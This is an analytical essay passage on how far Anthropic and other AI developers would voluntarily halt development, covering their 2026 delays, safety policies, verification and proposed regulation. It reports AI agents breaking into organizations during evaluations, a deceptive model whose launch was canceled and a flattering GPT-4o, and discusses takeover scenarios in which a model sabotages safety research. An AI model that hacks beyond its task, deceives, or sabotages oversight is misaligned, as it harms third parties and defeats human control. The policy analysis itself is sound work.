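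In hindsight, Anthropic may have given up one of the best opportunities in the history of software. But the decision rule depends on what a company believes when it decides, and Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less. In the summer of 2022, hardly anyone expected a chatbot to attract a million users within days. Anthropic was also a small company that might have struggled to serve so many people.

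TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that many people in AI safety saw the delay as a sign that Anthropic valued safety above money and acclaim. This reputation mostly survived as the company raised more than $7 billion and released three generations of Claude. It seems to have helped with hiring, since Amodei writes that many recruits joined because they knew Anthropic for some responsible practice. A company that halts can recover part of what it loses through these benefits, so the halt is less of a sacrifice than it looks at the time.

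### Four months without a public Mythos

Anthropic had a much clearer idea of what it was giving up when it held back Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

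Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos is strong evidence of restraint. It kept the finished model from most customers for four months because of what people might do with it, even though outsiders had no embarrassing screenshots to post. It also had a selfish reason to wait, since a criminal who used Mythos to break into a hospital would have badly damaged Anthropic too. But a company that cared only about its image might have released the model with weaker safeguards and hoped for the best, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat.

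The wait seems to have done some good. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same post, Amodei said the four months gave many companies a head start on AI systems with strong hacking abilities. That head start was useful only while nobody else offered such a system. By October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

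How much of its lead Anthropic gave up depends on the rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely, for instance by learning from the outputs of released American models and copying techniques that have already worked. When an American company delays a release, its Chinese rivals also have to wait for a new model to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. Anthropic probably lost most of its several-month lead to OpenAI and Google, which depend less on copying.

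ChinaTalk also points out that delaying a release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. The four months are therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up sales than that it would stop using a model like Agent-4.

Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. 新智元 reports that Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done over the past year that looked like racing, including ordering $500 billion of computing power and letting Claude lead 26% of its research and development. Calvin thought Anthropic's employees would have seen the same list as proof of recklessness if it had described OpenAI.

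Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, including the Mythos delay. His list has the same weakness as the list of famous reversals, because he chose cases in which Anthropic gave something up. Calvin's list is selective in the other direction, so neither shows how often Anthropic chooses safety when it is expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

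### A suspension that Anthropic did not choose

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it had to suspend both models entirely for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that it did so to comply with American export controls, which limit the technology that companies may make available abroad. The models' capabilities had triggered the controls, so the Trump administration, rather than Anthropic, made the decision. According to Fortune, the administration restricted and selectively released advanced models that summer "with few rules or transparency".

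This halt is almost no evidence that Anthropic would halt of its own accord, because continuing would have meant breaking the law. It therefore fails the second premise of the argument from reversals, which needs voluntary cases. It looked like Anthropic's most drastic halt of the year because it took the company's best models away from customers who were already using them, and a list of reversals that recorded only dates and products would probably put it at the top.

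The suspension shows that a frontier developer can withdraw its strongest products for weeks and survive, and that a government can force it to withdraw them. Officials soon put similar pressure on OpenAI, which had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split the model into restricted tiers because its capabilities resembled those that had led to the action against Anthropic. Someone who doubts that companies will stop on their own could find this more reassuring than any voluntary pause. But the government acted on models that were already on the market, and a model like Agent-4 would not have been released.

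### Pauses after Claude broke into three organizations

Later that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosure among similar ones from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

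Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, the kind of test in which the break-ins had happened. It also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in its higher-risk environments, the simulated workplaces and computer systems where a model practices tasks. It disclosed both steps on 31 August.

These pauses resembled OpenAI's from the same weeks but were narrower. OpenAI stopped all RL on the newest models it intended to release, whereas Anthropic stopped only the riskier part and could continue with the rest. The narrower scope may have been proportionate, since Amodei wrote in his September essay that the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere were similar to the Hugging Face break-in but less severe. He also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

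Anthropic deserves some credit for reviewing old test records that no outsider had asked to see, because it could have avoided embarrassment by leaving them alone. But once it found the break-ins, it had strong reasons to pause that had nothing to do with a takeover. It had to tell three victims what had happened, and another break-in during the same kind of test would have been very hard to explain.

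### The delays announced on 30 November

No such incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so this was a halt near the top of the ladder, although it applied to one model at one company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and would wait longer if necessary.

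Anthropic has described how it is using the time. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. It now checks how a significant new algorithm would affect safety and monitoring before using it in training.

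Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry. Even if most were minor, the worry about stolen weights seems to have been reasonable. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published after *AI 2027*, the order to terminate Agent-4 comes too late because Chinese hackers have already stolen its weights. Better security could make a real halt more likely to work.

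Two other delays concern finished models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. Johnson presents the six weeks as a delay to this release, but the essay gives that figure for pretraining, and the release pause lasts until the classifiers improve.

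Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting how employees could use it while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. News reports gave this step less attention than the others, but it is probably the most relevant to a takeover. OpenBrain's safety team wanted to stop the internal use of Agent-4, and Anthropic, a real developer, restricted its own employees' use of a new model before any known accident. It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up, since it didn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted.

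As a last step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any future model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own rule requires.

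A two-week waiting period would have helped OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*. Its leaders had to interpret the warning signs when their research already depended on Agent-4, and a wait would have allowed some testing before that dependence began. However, Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Agent-4 appears to sabotage safety research, and under this rule it could have done so from the first day.

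### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate puts the figure slightly too low.

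The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff and its existing models can keep developing better algorithms and testing ideas at a smaller scale, and the January run will benefit from what they learn. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let D be the length of the delay in days, a the speed of research with the models the company already has, and b the speed with the new one. Then

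days lost = D × (1 − a/b)

If the new model would have raised the speed of research from 1.9 to 2.0 times the speed without AI, a 42-day delay would set research back by 42 × (1 − 1.9/2.0), or about two days. If the company had stopped all research, the 1.9 would be zero and it would lose the full 42 days. These speeds are invented. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, and its published figures are the medians of a wide range of results.

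By the same reasoning, the shorter 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. The AI Futures Project expects each new model to speed up research considerably during takeoff, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. If each model made research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, a 14-day wait would delay research by 14 × (1 − 1/1.5), or about 4.7 days. Over six models, the delays would add up to four weeks.

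Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model separately for a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI). They also attribute the modest delays to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
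|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Even so, as Gould and Bostock point out, none of the delays is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

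All these numbers come from one model of a takeoff that has not happened, so nobody can test them yet. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and might be inclined to find smaller measures inadequate. But Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer ones.

Some evidence suggests that the two-to-three-day figure is too low. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that shows pretraining improving remarkably fast over the past year or so. If pretraining has become more important to progress, delaying it should set a developer back further. On the other hand, Pachocki has himself proposed limits on pretraining and concedes that they would not account for advances made in other ways. Lifland's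 estimate also covers only the training run, whereas Anthropic is moving over 100 people to safety projects, many of whom would presumably have made its models more capable.

Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and releases its next model six weeks late, customers may see its lead shrink by nearly half. If its underlying research falls behind by only two or three days, it loses about 3% of the same lead. The research figure matters more in a fast takeover, where the decisive model may never go on sale.

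This is a problem for anyone who cites the delay as proof that Anthropic would halt even if it had to give up a lot. If Lifland is right, the delay added very little safety, but Anthropic also gave up very little of the kind of lead that matters most to its leaders. If Amodei is right and Anthropic gave up a lot, the delay should also have slowed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by more than a few days. It is hard to argue that Anthropic gave up a lot for almost no safety benefit, unless most of the loss was commercial.

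### Delaying without an incident

Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the pretraining delay. This sets it apart from the withdrawals of Tay and the flattering GPT-4o, from Anthropic's pauses in the summer, and from OpenAI's in September. R was low in the decision rule because few people would have criticized Anthropic for starting a training run on schedule. A delay under these conditions is better evidence that a developer cares about preventing harm.

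But Anthropic was under some outside pressure. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that the announcement came just weeks after METR reported how much Anthropic's development had sped up. Anthropic had decided on a delay before METR published, so the report can't have caused it, but Amodei's September essay had already made it awkward to continue at full speed.

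Anthropic also had something to gain. Amodei was asking Congress to regulate the whole industry, and that request is more persuasive from a company that has slowed down voluntarily. He openly describes such steps as a way to get other companies to follow. If they do, Anthropic recovers some of the lead it gave up, and everyone is safer. This motive is respectable, but it would be weaker in an emergency the public didn't know about.

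The delay may also have been well timed. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic now worries less about Chinese companies catching up, and notes that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. OpenAI's largest run lost at most about 50 days to its pauses, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic's, so the companies' relative positions may have changed little.

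RogerDearnaley also explains why Anthropic might delay for six weeks but refuse to stop altogether. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it and a 60% chance if a rival does. In the decision rule, Δp is −0.20, so stopping alone would make things worse. Short delays avoid this problem if they use up only part of the lead. If its leaders believe this, Anthropic's delays are sincere but a poor guide to what it would do if one more delay would let a rival overtake it.

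### The prospectus, the new models and the share price

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, makes the case for doubt. It points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, had already told investors that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The post complains that the delay was presented as a risk before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards.

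The earlier disclosure also supports Anthropic's account. A company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The disclosure shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay and did not invent it for publicity. Telling investors about slower progress just before asking them for money is uncomfortable, although the law may have left Anthropic little choice.

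Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime. Tech Trenches dates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* confirms that Anthropic updated both model families in recent months. These updates are consistent with the hold on new releases, which Anthropic described as recent. But they gave customers new models to use during the delay, and Anthropic had new products to sell when it went public. Like OpenAI after it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic could wait without leaving a gap in what it sold.

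On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. For a company worth around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $200 billion. The timing alone does not establish that investors rewarded the delay, but if they did, Anthropic gained from it.

That conclusion has the same flaw as blaming Google's pause for Alphabet's loss of $97 billion. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The shares were already volatile, and The Straits Times reported that they had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, so it is unlikely to have caused such a jump. The rise shows at most that the announcement did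 not frighten investors.

### Can anyone check that a pause happened?

Tech Trenches' most serious complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A LessWrong reader, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would mostly be a normal gap between runs. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out, though it would be odd to warn investors about a planned gap.

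A pause in training is harder to verify than a product's withdrawal. When Microsoft took Tay offline, anyone could see that the tweets had stopped. Training happens inside data centers, and a company that has postponed a run may use the same chips for something else. An outsider would need to know what the company had planned, what it is running now, and whether the work it calls small-scale research is small.

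In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. These are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. In principle, they could confirm that pretraining had not begun in November and check whether the security work was finished in January. However, thezvi writes that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see the details of a training run may have to take the company's word for its timing.

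The waiting period would be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new model version, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. If it later swapped in a different model, the fingerprint would no longer match. The auditor would still need access to the company's systems to confirm that nobody had used the model early, and someone would have to decide which work counts as safety testing. A hash also can't prove that a company hasn't started training a new model.

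For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's reputation and its employees. Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, expected that someone would blow the whistle if the company used such a public promise as cover for racing ahead. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought Amodei would not fake a pause, because Anthropic would lose people's trust for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. The gain would no longer be minor then, and a halt would matter most in those months.

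## Do the companies' own rules commit them to a costly halt?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their 2026 halts case by case, and either could have chosen differently. A written rule could make the next halt more predictable. If a company has promised to stop under stated conditions, outsiders can check whether those conditions hold, and managers who want to stop can cite the promise to colleagues who don't. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

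### From a flattering chatbot to a canceled launch

Companies adopt some rules after small failures. On 2 May 2025, days after rolling back a flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI pledged to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to act on rough measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

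If the pledge led to the cancellation, inexpensive reversals matter more than their low cost suggests, because a company can turn an embarrassment into a rule that later stops a more dangerous system. The pledge came first, which is consistent with its being a cause, but better evidence would be launch review minutes or a participant's statement naming the 2025 rule as a reason. It would also help to know whether OpenAI launched other models between the pledge and the cancellation despite similar results. Published accounts of the cancellation contain none of this.

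OpenAI also had other reasons to cancel after its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pledge has real force inside the company, and that OpenAI would have canceled with 95% probability if it does and 80% probability if everyone had forgotten it. The cancellation then raises the 50% only to about 54% (0.475 / 0.875). These numbers are invented, but any reader who thinks OpenAI would probably have canceled anyway should get a similar result.

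The cancellation also didn't test the hardest part of the pledge, which is to let testers' impressions outweigh good evaluation results. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly in formal evaluations, so the results matched the worries about it. In August 2025, three months after making the pledge, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of its users' protests. This didn't break the pledge, because the pledge covered launches and not the return of a withdrawn model.

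### What Anthropic's policy requires

Safety frameworks address more serious dangers than a chatbot's conversational style. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's contribution. Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. If computing power and algorithms would each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in the same year.

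In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

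Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind. If OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, had adopted this policy, it could have kept using Agent-4 without violating the policy. Its Chinese competitor was two months behind, and OpenBrain had no strong evidence that the competitor was careful.

Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant. If the threshold were three months, a company six months ahead might have to delay for up to three months while its rival narrowed the gap, but a company two months ahead would not have to delay at all. Anthropic has therefore committed itself to halting mainly when it has a long lead and would lose relatively little by stopping.

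As the decision rule showed, a halt achieves less when a careless rival is close behind, so someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe might write a similar clause. But such a clause offers little assurance of a halt in a race as close as the one between the leading American companies.

Anthropic says in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in some cases where the policy doesn't require it, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). It apparently went beyond the policy's requirements when it delayed pretraining in the autumn, since it did not present the delay as something the policy required.

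Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and may continue. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. This check is useful because managers in a close race would be more tempted to use that argument than any other.

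NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. But all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over holding a model back for a couple of months. Each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost each at least $2 billion.

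### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's promise was much broader before February 2026. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Many people understood this as a promise to pause alone if necessary.

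Williams and Freund point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, a rewrite dated 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic now commits to a less strict set of safeguards whatever other developers do, and recommends the stricter ones for the whole industry.

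Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. No single company determines the total risk, and if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible without government help, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. This problem could delay a halt in a fast takeover, when the evidence would go out of date even sooner.

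Holden Karnofsky, who had warned in 2023 that developers have strong incentives to deploy quickly, led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that Anthropic had made it easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", though it had always been able to revise the policy. Readers disagreed about how much leeway the older promises had left. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post quotes an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay development "if needed", and finds it odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

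Critics object that the old pledge was useful even if Anthropic might not have kept it. Williams and Freund argue that because Anthropic had promised not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, doing so would have caused a scandal and possibly brought in regulators. The pledge was therefore an example of tying hands. They expect less outcry over a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is high and explains why it is proceeding. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

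Even so, Williams and Freund ended up with a more positive view than they started with. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. But the honest statement is discouraging for outsiders trying to predict a halt, because the company that had gone furthest in promising to stop concluded that it couldn't commit to stopping alone.

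The timing of the rewrite is also uncomfortable, because Anthropic changed the rule just as it was getting close to the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it said its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level. The rewrite dropped the lower threshold and kept only something close to the higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, so it wasn't ignoring the danger.

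Karnofsky had defended frequent revision before he led the rewrite. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares safety commitments to an early version of a product, which a company tries out and improves as it finds problems. Revising this way may be the quickest way to get good rules. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. It has to publish any change by the day the change takes effect, so outsiders would notice if it removed a stopping rule, but perhaps only on the day the rule would have applied.

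### The rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers also have rules on stopping, and all of them take rivals into account in some way. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with versions the other three published in early 2025 and may have revised since.

| Developer | What can trigger a stop | Who decides | What changes if a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument, in the two situations above | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | The duty to delay ends with the significant lead |
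| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model with "critical" capabilities, before OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group and board oversight | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A dangerous capability that available safeguards can't handle; a hold is one possible response | Internal governance councils | Adoption of the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
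| Meta, February 2025 | A "critical" risk that Meta can't reduce | Senior leadership | A model counts as critical only if it uniquely enables a catastrophe |

OpenAI's clause on rivals is more specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders could therefore catch OpenAI breaking at least the promise to announce. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when Anthropic believes its lead is no longer significant, and outsiders can't easily check that belief.

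Meta's rule has no separate clause on rivals, but the word "uniquely" has a similar effect. If a competitor's model already makes a catastrophe possible, Meta can argue that its own model adds nothing unique. Successive companies could each make the same argument by pointing to the model before theirs.

OpenAI's restrictions on work with Astra in August 2026 suggest that a written threshold can still have some influence, but the rule slowed the company only until its own people were satisfied.

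### What rivals did in the autumn

Anthropic's lead clause makes its competitors' behavior part of the rule, and this began to matter in practice in November 2026. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it might be close to its AI research threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall progress and the models it expected to build.

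The technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans stronger security, closer monitoring of its AI development, more alignment testing and public Risk Reports with outside review. These measures do not include a halt. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached such a level without the required safeguards, unless it used the escape clause. Williams and Freund note that this gave the company a reason not to admit reaching a threshold. Its announcement, nine days before its shares began trading, is some evidence that dropping the pledge made it more candid, though it also had legal duties to inform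 investors.

The first half of the lead clause may therefore already apply, depending on how soon Anthropic expects its next models. The second half is harder to satisfy because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have something similar. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan blog, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

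These releases came after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed slower development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's September essay soon after it appeared. Google hadn't promised to stop releasing models, and Anthropic and OpenAI also released new ones that autumn. Google's releases don't show whether it trained faster or slower while the other two paused, but a manager at Anthropic could cite them to argue that the company no longer had a significant lead.

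Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of the Muse model as an argument against a coordinated slowdown. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals, but it began before OpenAI's September pause, so it is not evidence of whether Meta would use a rival's halt to catch up. Governments gave the companies little reason to expect such restraint from one another. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

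### Amodei's promise to stop

Amodei's promise is broader than anything in Anthropic's policy. In his November essay, he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no exception for rivals, so taken literally, it would require Anthropic to stop even if it were two weeks behind Google.

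It is very weak as a commitment, though. It specifies no test result that would change Anthropic's mind, and no outsider who could decide that the point had come. It also leaves open whether Anthropic would stop the next training run, all research or the sale of existing models. If Anthropic carried on after alarming results, it could always say it still believed safe AI was possible, and nobody could prove otherwise. Microsoft's promise to bring Tay back only when it was "confident" had the same defect.

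The promise also depends on a belief that Anthropic's leaders have reason to keep, since they would lose their lead and much of their wealth by stopping. In a related complaint, Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects that it would discover its mistake and then stop.

The promise is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, in which the company warns that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because that developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. That argument would still apply, perhaps with more force, if Anthropic decided that AI was too dangerous to build and its rivals disagreed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Thezvi lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms, including one of Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".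 A company that believes this will find it very hard to give up first place for safety's sake. Amodei takes a more moderate view in his essay, writing that setting a good example still works to some extent from behind.

The promise may still be sincere. Anthropic has given up revenue for safety before, and its employees would presumably remind Amodei of his words. A firmer promise might, for example, commit Anthropic to stop using a model for 90 days if outside evaluators found it sabotaging safety research in two separate tests. Outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had kept that promise, which they can't do with the one in the essay.

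### Laws that would take the choice away

In a passage of the November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he was already calling in June for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

His November proposals go further and would let a regulator block a model's commercial release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a related power to block models above certain capability thresholds when their safeguards have not kept up. The power over internal use would matter most for a model like Agent-4.

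A law would also remove the best excuse for continuing, because if a regulator can stop every American developer, none loses its lead over the others by obeying. Chinese developers would still be a concern. Someone would also have to decide whether a model was too dangerous, using the same ambiguous evidence that divided OpenBrain's committee. Lifland expects such decisions to be contested whatever the procedure, but supports giving regulators the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

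The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how much computing power developers may spend on AI research, which wouldn't require judging each model. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States might usefully start with its own rules before reaching an international agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that two of the project's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, think model-by-model approval could be worse than useless. Regulators don't know how to measure future dangers reliably, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval.

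A different advantage of a mandatory waiting period is that nobody would first have to prove that a model was dangerous. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. OpenBrain's safety team needed six of ten votes to stop, but under this proposal the company would have had to wait by default, and anyone who wanted an exception would have had to argue for it. The AI Futures Project finds the proposed period too short but thinks the method is promising.

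Other critics worry about the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules in their own favor. The first worry is plausible, since the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models that summer with little explanation. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

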